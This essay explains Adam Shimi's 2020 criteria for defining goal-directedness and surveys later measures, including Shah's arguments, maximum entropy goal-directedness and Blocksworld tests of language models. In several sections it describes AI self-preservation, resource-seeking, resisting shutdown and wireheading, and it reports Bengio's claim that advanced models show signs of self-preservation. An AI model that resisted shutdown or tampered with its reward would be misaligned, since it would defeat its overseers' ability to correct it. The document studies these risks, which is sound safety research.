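# "Goal-Directedness: What Success Looks Like": Adam Shimi's criteria for a good definition of goal-directedness

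## The question the post asks and the answer it gives

Goal-directedness is the property of trying to accomplish a goal. A person looking for lost keys has it, unlike a falling rock, and most people would say a chess program has some. The concept matters in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, because many arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous depend on the assumption that the systems pursue goals. On 16 August 2020, the researcher Adam Shimi published a two-minute post, *Goal-Directedness: What Success Looks Like*, on the Alignment Forum, an online forum for technical AI safety work. Shimi asks what a good formalization of goal-directedness, meaning a precise and usually mathematical definition, would have to achieve, but he doesn't propose one. He frames the answer as an optimization problem, in which the definition should stay as close as possible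 to our intuitions about goals while ensuring that less goal-directed systems can still be useful and lack certain safety problems.

### The dispute behind the post

The background argument is roughly that an agent, whatever it cares about, does best to give each outcome a consistent number, higher for outcomes it prefers, and to act so that the expected total is as high as possible. A function that assigns these numbers is called a utility function. On this argument, advanced AI systems will therefore tend to pursue goals, and very capable systems that pursue goals are dangerous. Katja Grace reconstructed the argument along these lines in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), a reply to the argument's best-known critic, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah.

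Shah's *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018) explains why goal-directed systems would be dangerous with the Misspecified Goal argument, which says that a very intelligent system will make long-term plans, and that those plans will work against people if its designers got the goal even slightly wrong. Two more specific problems matter for Shimi's post, convergent instrumental subgoals and wireheading. Convergent instrumental subgoals are aims that help with almost any final goal, such as staying in operation or gaining resources. For example, nobody has to program a coffee-fetching robot to resist its off switch, because it can't fetch coffee when it's off. Wireheading is when a system tampers with its own reward signal instead of doing the task the signal should measure, as when a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no dirt covers its camera.

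In four posts that ended with *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (2019), Shah asked whether advanced AI must pursue goals, but did not formally define goal-directedness. Searching through possible actions does not seem to be enough, since a program could search for actions beginning with the letter A. Many humans also pursue goals with no explicit goal stored in the brain. Shah's main illustration is a pair of tic-tac-toe players, one that works out the best move from the rules and one that looks up each move in a giant table. They have the same policy, the rule by which a system chooses its action in each situation, so nobody could tell them apart by watching them play. If the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses, the first player still plays perfectly and the second plays terribly, which suggests that only the first was trying to win. Shah admitted having no theoretical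 way to separate real goals from contrived ones such as "follow this exact table". In June 2020, commenting on one of Shimi's earlier posts, *Focus* (2020), Shah still wrote that goal-directedness "has eluded a good definition so far".

Shimi took two propositions from Shah's posts. The first is that a less goal-directed system need not be trivial or uncompetitive. The second is that being less goal-directed removes some safety problems, and Shimi gave convergent instrumental subgoals and wireheading as examples. If both are true, AI safety researchers have good reason to work on less goal-directed systems. But both propositions compare systems by their goal-directedness, which nobody had defined, so Shimi wanted a definition.

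Shimi was working on the question with Michele Campolo, Joe Collman and Sabrina Tang, whom he thanks in the post. The post appears to belong to their sequence *Toying With Goal-Directedness*, which is for "not fully polished posts" that reflect individual authors' views more than a group consensus. Shimi mentions a sequence that already contains a couple of posts, which in August 2020 fits *Toying*, where *Focus* had appeared in June. The more systematic sequence *Deconfusing Goal-Directedness* opened only on 9 November 2020, with Shimi's *Why You Should Care About Goal-Directedness* (2020). The specification is therefore best read as one person's working note. It drew almost no response. In 2026 the LessWrong tag page *Goal-Directedness* listed it with 9 points and no comments, while a literature review from January 2021 had 80 points and 21 comments. Any debate about the criteria took place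 under later posts.

### The specification, step by step

To explain how a definition of an informal concept can be tested, Shimi drew on Vanessa Kosoy, whose learning-theoretic agenda aims at a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. In the 2018 version of the agenda, Kosoy compared philosophy with science. On her view, scientists prefer simple theories that fit the data, and philosophers can similarly prefer simple theories that fit intuition where intuition feels reliable, which is in situations that are simple, familiar or already thought about at length. Philosophers can also apply a theory to a new case and see whether its conclusion seems right after enough reflection. Kosoy called this approach "quasiscientific" and did not claim that it settles how to do philosophy in general.

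Kosoy still uses this method. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she mostly stands behind the philosophy of the earlier version and again describes starting from plausible assumptions and building a theory. She counts it as evidence in the theory's favour if it explains things, connects with other fields or proves useful in practice. Her purpose differs from Shimi's, because the solution she envisions relies on AI that pursues the right goals, while Shimi borrowed her way of judging theories for a question about systems that pursue goals less.

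The first step is to fit the main intuitions about goal-directedness. Shimi mentioned three ideas from the group's earlier posts that try to capture some of them: focus (how hard a system is trying, regardless of its skill), short descriptions (naming a goal is a compact way to describe what a system does) and locality (how far from the system one must look to check whether it has reached its goal). He thought the research community should agree on the core intuitions through discussion. The task is then to find a definition whose "distance" from those intuitions is at or near the minimum.

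This would be enough for a purely philosophical project, but Shimi also needed the concept to settle whether Shah was right, so he turned the two propositions into constraints that a definition must satisfy. The usefulness constraint is that less goal-directed systems are not necessarily trivial, and the safety constraint is that they do not have the safety problems in question.

Shimi stated all this in words, and the notation here is not his. Let a definition f give every system s a degree of goal-directedness f(s), let I stand for the agreed intuitions, and let d(f, I) be the distance between the two. Let t be the score below which a system counts as less goal-directed. The problem is then:

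**minimize d(f, I) over all definitions f, subject to U(f) and S(f)**

- U(f), the usefulness constraint: at least one system with f(s) below t is useful and competitive.
- S(f), the safety constraint: every system with f(s) below t lacks convergent instrumental subgoals and does not wirehead.

Shimi counted two outcomes as success. The positive answer is finding a definition that meets both constraints and is close enough to the intuitions about goal-directedness. This would vindicate Shah and justify investment in less goal-directed approaches. The negative answer is showing that no definition meeting the constraints comes close enough to those intuitions, which would mean that any concept satisfying the constraints has no real link to goal-directedness.

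The negative answer is much harder to establish because it requires an argument about every possible definition, including those nobody has thought of, whereas the positive answer requires only one good definition and an argument that it meets the constraints. Shimi expected that research might reach neither, and wrote that good evidence for one or the other would already be a big step. If the answer is negative, safe and useful systems of some unusual kind might still exist, but "less goal-directed" would be the wrong description to use when searching for them.

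His plan of work followed from the problem. He would concentrate on fitting the intuitions, check from time to time whether the resulting theory survived the constraints, change it where it did not, and repeat. His reason for this order was practical: without some attempt at a formalization he did not know how to study usefulness or safety at all. (He reconsidered the order within months.)

### Two definitions that fail

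Two deliberately bad definitions show how the parts of the problem work together. To compare them, we need some distance, however crude. Take three judgements that most people would make with confidence:

1. The tic-tac-toe player that works out its moves is more goal-directed than the one with the table.
2. A person looking for keys is more goal-directed than a flood.
3. A decent Go program that keeps losing to a stronger one is more goal-directed than a program that places its stones at random.

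Let the distance be the share of these that a definition gets wrong, with a tie counting as wrong.

The first definition equates goal-directedness with how much a system changes the world. The two tic-tac-toe players score the same because they make identical moves. The flood scores far higher than the person. The two Go programs score the same or nearly so, since each puts stones on a board. The distance is 3 out of 3, the worst possible.

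The usefulness constraint fails too. The systems at the bottom of this scale leave everything as it was by doing nothing. Even a program that only answers questions changes what its users go on to do, and the better its advice, the higher it scores. One could raise the threshold t until some useful systems fall below it, but that would not improve the fit to intuitions. A low score does not guarantee safety either. A wireheading machine that sits idle while it writes the highest possible value into its own reward register scores close to zero, because it barely affects anything outside itself.

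If goal-directedness instead means having convergent instrumental subgoals, systems with a low score lack those subgoals by definition, so the first half of the safety constraint holds without any research. (The definition would also have to include wireheading to cover it.) This definition ranks the person above the flood, since people try to stay alive and gather resources. But it misses the other two judgements, because none of the tic-tac-toe players or Go programs tries to survive or gain power, so its distance is 2 out of 3. Shah had identified the underlying problem in 2018, writing that gaining power "feels like a consequence of goal-directed behavior, and not its defining characteristic", because power helps with many goals and a goal-directed agent pursues a particular one.

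This second definition has a worse defect than its score. It makes Shah's second proposition true by definition, when the proposition was supposed to be a claim about AI systems that could have turned out false. The open question moves to the usefulness constraint, where it becomes whether a competitive advanced system can do without convergent subgoals. The requirement to fit intuitions rules out this kind of relabelling, so a great deal depends on how one measures the fit.

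### What the specification leaves open

Shimi called the result a "clean description of the problem". The outline is clean, but several of its parts have no content yet.

Shimi gave no threshold for "good enough", so the same facts can count as a positive or a negative answer depending on the threshold chosen. Someone satisfied with a definition that gets one in three clear judgements right could accept the definition by convergent subgoals, provided it also met the usefulness criterion.

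He also did not say whether the same system has to meet both constraints. In the notation above it does, because some system below t is useful and every system below t is safe. But "every" is a strong reading of Shimi's words, and under it a single unusual system that scores low and wireheads would rule out a definition. Shah's proposition, as Shimi reports it, is the weaker claim that being less goal-directed removes some safety issues. Suppose goal-directedness is scored from 0 to 1, useful systems exist only at 0.5 or above, and the safety problems disappear only below 0.2. Then some less goal-directed systems are useful and others are safe, but none are both. That would hardly justify the research investment Shimi had in mind. His conclusion needs the stronger reading, or at least one useful system that is also safe.

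Shimi's final formulation also drops simplicity. He quotes with approval Kosoy's requirements that a theory be simple and fit intuition, but he keeps only the fit. Without simplicity, the problem may have a trivial solution. A definition could list every clear case with its intuitive verdict, then give a high score to any other system that is dangerous or useless and a low score to any that is safe and useful. This definition has a distance of zero, and it meets both constraints as long as at least one safe and competitive system exists and no clear case of low goal-directedness is itself dangerous. But like the tic-tac-toe table, it gets the listed cases right without explaining why they come out as they do. Requiring simplicity would exclude it, but someone would then have to decide how much fit to give up for a simpler definition.

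The largest gap is that the distance is left undefined. In *Focus*, Shimi had suggested comparing deterministic policies by their Hamming distance, which counts the situations in which two policies choose different actions. There is no such direct measure of the distance between a definition and human judgements. People hold some of these judgements more firmly than others, disagree about many, and, on Kosoy's account, may revise some after reflection, so the target can change while the work goes on. The crude count used above gives three judgements equal weight, and a different three could have reversed the ranking of the two definitions. Someone has to choose the cases that a definition must get right before anyone can minimize the distance.

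## Fitting the intuitions

Defining a goal-directed system as one that maximizes some utility function doesn't work, because every system fits that definition. For any system, we can define a utility function that gives 1 to exactly what the system did and 0 to every other history, and the system maximizes that function. A stone lying in a field maximizes a utility function that rewards lying in that field, and a robot that only twitches maximizes one that rewards those twitches. Shah published this argument in December 2018. When Shimi, Campolo and Collman reviewed the responses two years later, they found people who disputed the conclusions Shah drew from it but nobody who disputed the argument itself.

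This definition gives every system the top score. The three judgements about tic-tac-toe players, floods and Go programs all become ties, so the distance is 3 out of 3. No system falls below the threshold t either, so none can be both useful and less goal-directed. A workable definition has to exclude such contrived goals and keep ordinary ones, such as "human well-being", Shah's example in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*.

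### Focus

Focus measures how hard a system is trying, even if it keeps losing, as the Go program AlphaGo does against its successor AlphaZero. Shimi proposed to compute focus in three steps:

1. Describe the goal as a set of states, such as all the board positions in which the program has won. Give a reward of 1 in those states and 0 everywhere else.
2. Collect the policies that reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on a reward) produces from this reward. Include the half-trained policies that come out when time or computing power is short.
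3. Measure the distance between the system's policy and this collection. The smaller the distance, the higher the focus.

Including half-trained policies allows bad players to count as focused on a goal. But training with no resources returns the policy it started from, so any policy would belong to the collection and every system would have maximal focus on every goal. Shimi therefore suggested a minimum amount of training, enough to update the estimate for every state at least once.

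Shah objected with an example. Someone who wants to eat sweet things bites into an unfamiliar fruit and finds it bitter. The policies in the collection have already learned about that fruit, so none of them would eat it. The bite therefore lowers the person's focus on sweet things, even though they took it because they wanted something sweet. Shimi called the example "spot on" as a criticism of his minimum, but replied that focus could still be high if such mistakes are rare, since one wrong choice in a thousand situations leaves a policy close to the collection. This reply works only in familiar surroundings. A system that is new to most of its environment will often make such mistakes, and Shah considers behaviour in new circumstances central to having a goal.

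Shimi also hoped to get some generalization by allowing more training methods, ideally all of them. Shah expected this to fail, because one possible method always outputs the same arbitrary policy when given goal G, and that policy would then count as focused on G.

Very broad goals cause another problem. If the goal is "any state at all", every policy reaches it and every system has full focus. Collman pointed out that a system that only fetches bananas would also be fully focused on "fetch me bananas or beat me at chess". Shimi wanted to discount goals by their triviality, so that a broad goal would need much more focus to count, but he gave no formula. By the end of the discussion he had dropped the minimum training requirement and suspected that reinforcement learning was the wrong tool, though he still believed that focus could be separated from competence in some way.

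The other two ideas that Shimi's August post mentions are less developed. Campolo's idea of short descriptions addresses contrived goals. "Leave the maze" describes a policy for mazes of any size, while a table of moves grows with the maze, and a goal that just copies the behaviour is no shorter than the table. Always choosing action A also has a short description, though, so brevity isn't sufficient for goal-directedness. Locality classifies goals by how far they reach. A thermostat's goal extends only to its own sensor, while a paperclip-maximising machine's goal covers paperclips anywhere in the universe.

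### Five tests from the literature

In January 2021 Shimi, Campolo and Collman published a literature review that gave the vague "distance" of the August post some content. They collected what philosophers, neuroscientists and AI safety researchers had written about goals, and drew five tests from it:

- **What goals are.** The possible goals can't be all utility functions. They must be a narrower class, or something else, such as goals built from the system's own concepts.
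- **Explainability.** The more goal-directed a system is, the better an explanation by goals should predict it, compared with a purely mechanical explanation.
- **Generalization.** More goal-directed systems should adapt better when their environment changes.
- **Far-sightedness.** More goal-directed systems should care about consequences further in the future.
- **Competence.** A system needs only a minimal ability to reach its goal, but the more goal-directed it is, the more efficiently it should move towards it.

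They did not claim that all five are correct. Far-sightedness comes almost entirely from AI safety writing, and a psychologist would call a rat goal-directed for pressing a lever to get food now. Some readers also disliked the method. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, wanted to start from the AI risk arguments instead. Still, anyone can check a proposed definition against the tests, which was not possible with an unspecified distance.

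They applied the tests to several proposals. One is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which holds that we should ascribe beliefs and desires to a system when doing so is a good way to predict it. Another is Kosoy's goal-directed intelligence, the most formal of the proposals.

| Test | Intentional stance | Goal-directed intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| What goals are | Not answered; "desire" keeps its everyday meaning | A utility function paired with beliefs about the world |
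| Explainability | Met by definition | Clear only for a perfect score |
| Generalization | Met, since good beliefs adapt to new situations | Met, as higher expected utility for a fixed goal |
| Far-sightedness | No requirement | No requirement |
| Competence | Met | Met |

The intentional stance fits the intuitions well, but it isn't a formalization. Dennett does not specify how much better a prediction must be, or whether accuracy or ease of calculation matters more. People also take the stance too readily. In the 1960s, users became attached to ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by picking out keywords and turning them into questions.

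Under Kosoy's definition, a policy has high goal-directed intelligence when matching its performance takes much more information than specifying its goal and starting beliefs. The definition measures complexity as the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces something. A policy has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if, for some goal and some set of starting beliefs, any policy that does at least as well, judged by those beliefs, needs a description at least g bits longer than the goal and beliefs together. The beliefs add more bits the further they depart from a standard prior that favours simple worlds.

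This handles contrived goals. A utility function that rewards exactly what the system did takes about as many bits to write down as the system's policy. The policy trivially does as well as itself, so no bits are left over for g. Efficiency also follows. If two policies have the same goal and the first has the higher score, some policy that matches the second is too short to match the first, so the second must do worse than the first.

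By the same reasoning, no system's score can exceed the length of its own description, because a system always matches itself. A short program that searches through every line of play in tic-tac-toe therefore gets a low score, even though it plays perfectly. This conflicts with Campolo's intuition that brevity is a sign of having a goal.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) had already proposed a computable version of Dennett's intentional stance. It compares two kinds of explanation for a system's actions. A "device" explanation maps inputs directly to outputs, and an "agent" explanation names a utility function that the system pursues with occasional random errors. Each kind gets a prior probability of one half, which is updated on the observed actions using Bayes' rule. In a small grid world, the method classed following walls as device behaviour and heading for a coloured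 balloon as agent behaviour. Shimi thought it a valuable first step but not a satisfying formalization of the intentional stance. The experiments used only four hand-picked goals. Agent explanations also assume that a system pursues its goal perfectly apart from occasional random errors, which doesn't describe an average chess player trying to beat a grandmaster.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

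MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also built on Dennett and produced the most fully worked-out measure so far. An analyst first chooses which variable counts as the system's decision and which utility function to test. For every level of success that some policy could reach, the analyst then finds the most random policy that reaches it. Such a policy has maximum entropy, meaning that it assumes nothing about the system except how well it does. The score shows how much better the best of these policies predicts the system's choices than blind guessing does:

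**MEG(π) = max over q of E[ Σ ( log₂ q(D | O) − log₂ (1/n) ) ]**

π is the system's actual policy, q ranges over the maximum entropy policies, D is a decision, O is what the system observes before making it, and n is the number of options. The sum is over all decisions, and the expectation E is over what happens when the system follows π. The result is in bits if the logarithms are base 2.

In one example, a mouse is in the middle of a corridor, with cheese on the left or the right. It sees where the cheese is and makes one move. The utility function gives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. Blind guessing gives each move a probability of one half, which is a log score of −1.

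- If the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.5, no policy in the set predicts it better than guessing, and it scores 0.
- At 0.8, the best predictor also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Its average log score is 0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2, or about −0.72, so the mouse scores about 0.28 bits.
- If it always goes towards the cheese, the best predictor is never wrong and the mouse scores 1 bit.

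MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so their scores for the last two mice, 0.19 and 0.69, are the same quantities in different units. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because its behaviour is just as far from accidental. The researchers note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

The measure excludes contrived goals by restricting what a utility function may depend on. If utility could depend on the actions, every system that never acts at random would get the maximum score. The analyst therefore picks target variables, such as whether the mouse ends up with the cheese, that don't include the actions. If the utility function is unknown, the analyst takes the highest score over a class of candidates. There are effectively three candidates in the cheese example, which favor getting the cheese, favor avoiding it, or are indifferent.

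MacDermott and colleagues proved that rescaling or shifting the utility function leaves the score unchanged, whereas under a simpler method borrowed from earlier work, doubling the utility numbers would make a mouse look more goal-directed. They also proved that the score is never negative. It is zero for uniformly random choices and for anything the system can't affect, and it reaches its maximum when the system takes the uniquely best (or worst) actions.

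The maximum score grows with the number of decisions. A mouse that makes ten choices like the one above, each right with probability 0.8, scores 2.8 bits, which is more than a flawless mouse scores for making one. Using a single threshold t for "less goal-directed" would require correcting for this, perhaps by dividing each score by its maximum.

They also ran small experiments in a grid world with a cliff. The score fell as they mixed more random moves into a good policy. It also fell when they enlarged the goal region from one square to four, since reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of trying. This is roughly the discount for triviality that Shimi wanted for focus. When the method could search for its own utility function, the score stayed high, because the policy still headed for the nearest goal squares and so looked strongly directed at them.

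Judged against the five tests, the measure gives a definite account of what goals are, although the analyst has to choose the target variables well. It meets the efficiency part of the competence test for any system that does better than chance.

The measure has more trouble with bad players. Suppose a Go program tries to win but loses every game to a stronger opponent that always answers a given move in the same way, and random play would lose 999 games in 1,000. The maximum entropy policy that best predicts the program is the most random policy that never wins. The program scores log₂(1/0.999), about 0.0014 bits, and a program that was trying to lose would get the same score. A finer target, such as the margin in points, would probably show that the first program was trying to win, but the analyst has to think of using it.

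Explainability is only half met, because the comparison is with random choice, not with a mechanical explanation. If the mouse is replaced with water and the cheese with low ground, the water always flows towards the low ground, so it scores 1 bit, the same as the perfect mouse. Orseau and colleagues' method offers a mechanical alternative in such cases, since a simple device also explains the water's movement.

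The measure fails the generalization test. It covers only the situations that the system encounters, so the two tic-tac-toe players get the same score as long as nobody changes the rules. Two nearly identical policies can even get very different scores if their first moves take them to separate parts of the environment.

The measure doesn't give extra weight to long-term goals either. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if a system can affect a distant target only through some earlier variables, its score for those variables is at least as high as its score for the target. A system that aims at an outcome next week must therefore also score as directed at the variables it acts through tomorrow, so there is no need to watch it for years to measure its goal-directedness.

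### Whether there is anything objective to measure

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective, and that a score shows only how well a formal model fits the system.

Rajcic and Søgaard rest part of their case on two unusual versions of the mouse example, one with no cheese and one where a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Random wandering is then as good as any other strategy, so it can't be distinguished from pursuing the goal. These examples do little to weaken the 2024 measure. If every policy earns the same utility, the maximum entropy policy chooses at random and every mouse scores 0. They acknowledge this score for the case without cheese, but object that all behaviours are then equally goal-directed. This is true, but it isn't a problem for the measure, because a shared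 score of 0 means that none of the behaviours count as goal-directed.

Their argument about how finely goals can be distinguished is much stronger. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. If the cheese is the only yellow thing in the corridor, "reach the cheese" and "reach something yellow" get the same score whatever the mouse does. Adding a yellow ball would separate these two goals but leave countless finer distinctions unresolved.

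The problem is even harder when there are other agents. If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, and such problems become exponentially harder to solve with known methods as the number of possible decisions grows.

Looking inside a system may not show whether it is goal-directed. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier did no better than chance at identifying a network's task from its raw weights. This is weak evidence against internal measures in general, because many different sets of weights can do the same job, and other researchers study a network's activity while it runs rather than its weights. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* takes the opposite position and proposes intervening in a system to test whether it has a mechanism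 that stores a goal or only appears to have a goal.

Behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only under strong assumptions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists them: the observer sees everything, the agent is optimal and generalizes perfectly, and the experimenter can design the agent's environments. Agents built on language models are unlikely to satisfy these assumptions.

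However, a measure can be useful without being absolute. Orseau and colleagues call the question of whether something is an agent "observer-relative". MacDermott and colleagues define their score relative to a set of candidate goals, but once the analyst has fixed the decision, the candidate goals and the environment, everyone gets the same number. Rajcic and Søgaard are willing to accept such measures as tools if researchers state their assumptions and use them in suitable settings, so the disagreement is smaller than their title suggests.

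Shimi's definition was supposed to give each system s a single degree of goal-directedness, f(s). A relative measure instead gives f(s, G), where G is the set of candidate goals, and a low value means only that no goal in G predicts the system's behavior much better than chance. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the score may be misleadingly low if a system pursues something nobody thought to measure. Such a system could fall below the threshold t because its goal was missing from G.

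## Whether less goal-directed systems can be useful and safer

A single system that scores low on goal-directedness but still competes with high-scoring systems would satisfy the usefulness constraint. Without an agreed definition, nobody can point to a clear case, so people have mostly debated whether such a system is possible and whether anyone would build it.

### Shah's case for usefulness

Shah defended a modest version of the claim, that no theorem about rational choice requires a very intelligent system to choose actions by searching through the options and rating their consequences. Programmers can write algorithms that work in other ways. He still expected AI to be goal-directed by default for economic reasons, but these leave room for alternatives in a way that a theorem would not. He wanted researchers to look for designs with the same benefits as goal-directed AI.

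Shah went through the incentives to build goal-directed AI in another post in January 2019. The simplest is that people have goals and will build AI to achieve them. Shah replied that this only makes the combination of person and AI goal-directed. For example, a person could decide each morning what the system should do, and the system could plan only for that day. He thought very powerful optimization over a single day was still probably dangerous. But he admitted that if a system is much more intelligent than its user, it is probably best to delegate nearly all decisions to it, and the system could then look mostly goal-directed.

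Goal-directed systems can also find solutions nobody would have thought of, such as move 37 in one of AlphaGo's games against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Shah considered this a good argument for goal-directed systems and offered only tentative alternatives, such as a system that learns human reasoning and runs it for longer than a human could.

He listed three kinds of design worth exploring:

- **An instruction-follower with common sense.** It takes on whatever goal a person states in ordinary language. It does not stop the person from changing the goal later, because it understands that nobody wants that.
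- **A corrigible system**, meaning one that lets people correct it or switch it off.
- **A collection of limited services.** One service might spend an hour making a long-term plan. Another might spend an hour on the next step and leave instructions for whatever runs after it.

Shah did not claim to know how to build any of them. The collection of services may count as less goal-directed under some definitions but not others, since each service may pursue its goal single-mindedly for its hour. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives no extra weight to long-term goals, so it could give every service a high score. A definition that met the far-sightedness test would score them lower.

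Wei Dai, who commented on Shah's post, was about equally pessimistic about both kinds of system. He argued that goal-directed agents are economically efficient "for free", while the designers of an alternative must achieve both efficiency and safety, and competition may push them back towards something close to a goal-directed agent. Shah answered that a system with some chance of causing a catastrophe is less efficient than it looks, though people might underestimate that chance or build the system anyway in a race. He agreed with Dai that the lack of a theory makes the alternatives confusing to think about, and called this their biggest downside.

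### Tools and agents

The economic argument goes back to the debate over "tool AI". Holden Karnofsky, who proposed the idea, described software that works out the best option and displays it, as Google Maps does with a route, and leaves a person to act. Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives two reasons to expect agents, which act for themselves, to displace tools.

First, people slow things down. If a human overseer takes up half the time needed for each decision in high-frequency trading, infinitely fast software would only double the speed. The human's share of the time also grows as the software improves, reaching about 91% when the software is ten times faster. People also make mistakes. In advanced chess, where players use chess programs during the game, humans at first improved on the programs' choices. But from about 2007, players increasingly won because an opponent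 made a human error, sometimes just a slip of the mouse.

Gwern's other reason is that agents learn better, because they can choose which data to study, which experiments to run and how long to spend on a problem. He also gives a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can restrict itself to giving answers and so can do anything a tool can. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn in which cases acting doesn't help.

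However, these arguments are about acting, while Shimi's constraint is about goals. Shah classed a system that imitates a person as an agent, since it acts in the world, but not as goal-directed. Gwern's examples of agency also include attention, the mechanism by which a neural network focuses its computation on the relevant parts of its input, and a network can do this without any lasting aim.

A competitive system also doesn't have to be the best one. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters could slow the adoption of agents, although "the pressure will always be there". His point about human overseers is harder for Shah to answer. Removing the overseer usually means giving the system longer tasks, and a system can't finish a long task unless it keeps working towards the same result when something goes wrong.

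### How hard language models try

In *Focus*, Shimi wanted to separate how hard a system tries from how good it is. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, found a practical way to do this for language models. Shah is one of the co-authors. They define goal-directedness as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal", and compute it as:

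**GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)**

A score of 1 means that the model did as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means that it did no better than random choice. Suppose the task is to build a tall tower, and random choices give 15 cm on average. Model A could reach 18 cm but only reaches 17 cm, so it scores 2/3. Model B measures badly and could reach only 16 cm, but it does so and scores 1. Model A builds the taller tower even though it is less goal-directed.

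The tests take place in Blocksworld, a simulated environment with three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. A model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has a typical error of 10% of the block's height. There are four main tasks:

- **Information gathering:** measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower from two of them.
- **Cognitive effort:** given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers so that the lower one is as high as possible.
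- **Plan and execute:** do the same, but also build the towers. Each action has a 20% chance of turning into a random one, and a Wikipedia excerpt interrupts 20% of the time.
- **Combined:** plan and build the two towers without knowing the heights in advance.

To estimate how well a model would do if it fully used its abilities, the researchers tested each ability separately. For instance, they asked the model only to estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated the whole task 10,000 times with errors of that size.

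In March and April 2025 they tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs per task for each number of blocks. Most models scored below 1 on some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. The two GPT-4 models were almost perfect at building a specified tower when that was all they had to do, but no better than the others when they also had to plan it. The models' ranking stayed roughly the same across the four tasks, which suggests the score reflects a fairly stable trait. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still fell short of full goal-directedness.

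Developers have since replaced all eight models, so the scores are out of date, but the method still matters for the usefulness constraint because it separates effort from ability. A very able system can therefore score low and still be useful, as Model A does. If goal-directedness were the same as success, every low-scoring system would perform badly and the constraint would fail by definition. Developers still have an economic reason to raise the score, since a higher score means better results for a model with fixed abilities. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that developers would have many reasons and chances to do this even without a published measure.

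The scores are much less informative about safety, because they cover only the goal in the prompt. If developers trained a model to keep its answers short, it may measure each block only once because it is pursuing brevity instead of accuracy. A model with a lasting goal of its own could also work hard on an assigned task or neglect it, depending on which helped that goal. A low score on assigned tasks therefore doesn't show that a system is less goal-directed in the sense the safety constraint requires.

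*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* examines a model's internal activity as well as its behaviour. The researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, find its way to a goal square in a grid. It chose an optimal move 97.3% of the time on 7×7 grids and 78.7% on 15×15 grids. To test whether its wrong moves came from not pursuing the goal or from misreading the grid, they trained a classifier to reconstruct the model's representation of the grid from its internal activity. On average, 57.9% of the wrong moves would have been right if that representation had been accurate, so many of them seem to come from misreading the grid. However, the reconstruction was only about 70% accurate, and changing the internal activity did not reliably change what the model did, so it isn't certain that the model uses the representation the classifier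 found.

### Which safety problems depend on goals

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that even AI systems with harmless goals will tend to behave in harmful ways unless their designers prevent it. One can lay out the core of the argument in five steps:

1. The system prefers some outcomes to others.
2. It can predict how its actions will affect those outcomes, including actions that change the system itself.
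3. For almost any set of preferences, having more resources, being more capable and staying in operation make the preferred outcomes more likely.
4. The system chooses the actions that it predicts will lead to the outcomes it prefers.
5. It therefore tends to gather resources, improve itself and resist being switched off.

The third step is a fact about the world that would be true even if no system pursued a goal. The second requires knowledge but no goal, since a program that only makes predictions could predict that a robot will fetch more coffee if it stays on. Steps 1 and 4 involve goal-directedness because they require preferences to control the choice of actions. If preferences don't control actions, the conclusion doesn't follow, which supports Shah's second proposition for systems that don't choose actions by their outcomes at all.

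What happens in between is less clear. A system whose goal expires this evening has no reason to acquire resources that will only be useful next year, but it still has a reason to avoid being switched off at noon. The safety constraint needs a threshold below which the subgoals disappear, and the argument doesn't give one.

High goal-directedness does not always produce these subgoals either. Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, proposes giving an AI the single final goal of being shut down, with barriers to shutdown that are removed once it has completed tasks for people. Such a system would be goal-directed but have less reason to hoard resources or resist being switched off. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a paper in *Philosophical Studies*, denies that rationality requires an agent to protect its current goal from change, another subgoal often listed. It argues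 that an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, so the agent isn't failing to take the means to any goal it has.

The grid-world study provides some experimental evidence on subgoals. When a locked door blocked the way, GPT-OSS-20B fetched the key and reached the goal in every run, so it can pursue a subgoal. When the door was removed and the key became useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. The researchers suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Picking up a key is very different from self-preservation, but the result shows that a model can collect something that looks useful out of habit, even when it doesn't help reach the goal.

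The same could be true of more worrying behaviour. When he launched the non-profit LawZero in 2025, the Turing Award-winning AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said that the most advanced systems "are already showing signs of self-preservation". If a model resists shutdown because it is imitating people in its training text who try to stay alive, Omohundro's argument doesn't explain the behaviour, and weakening the link between preferences and actions may not remove it.

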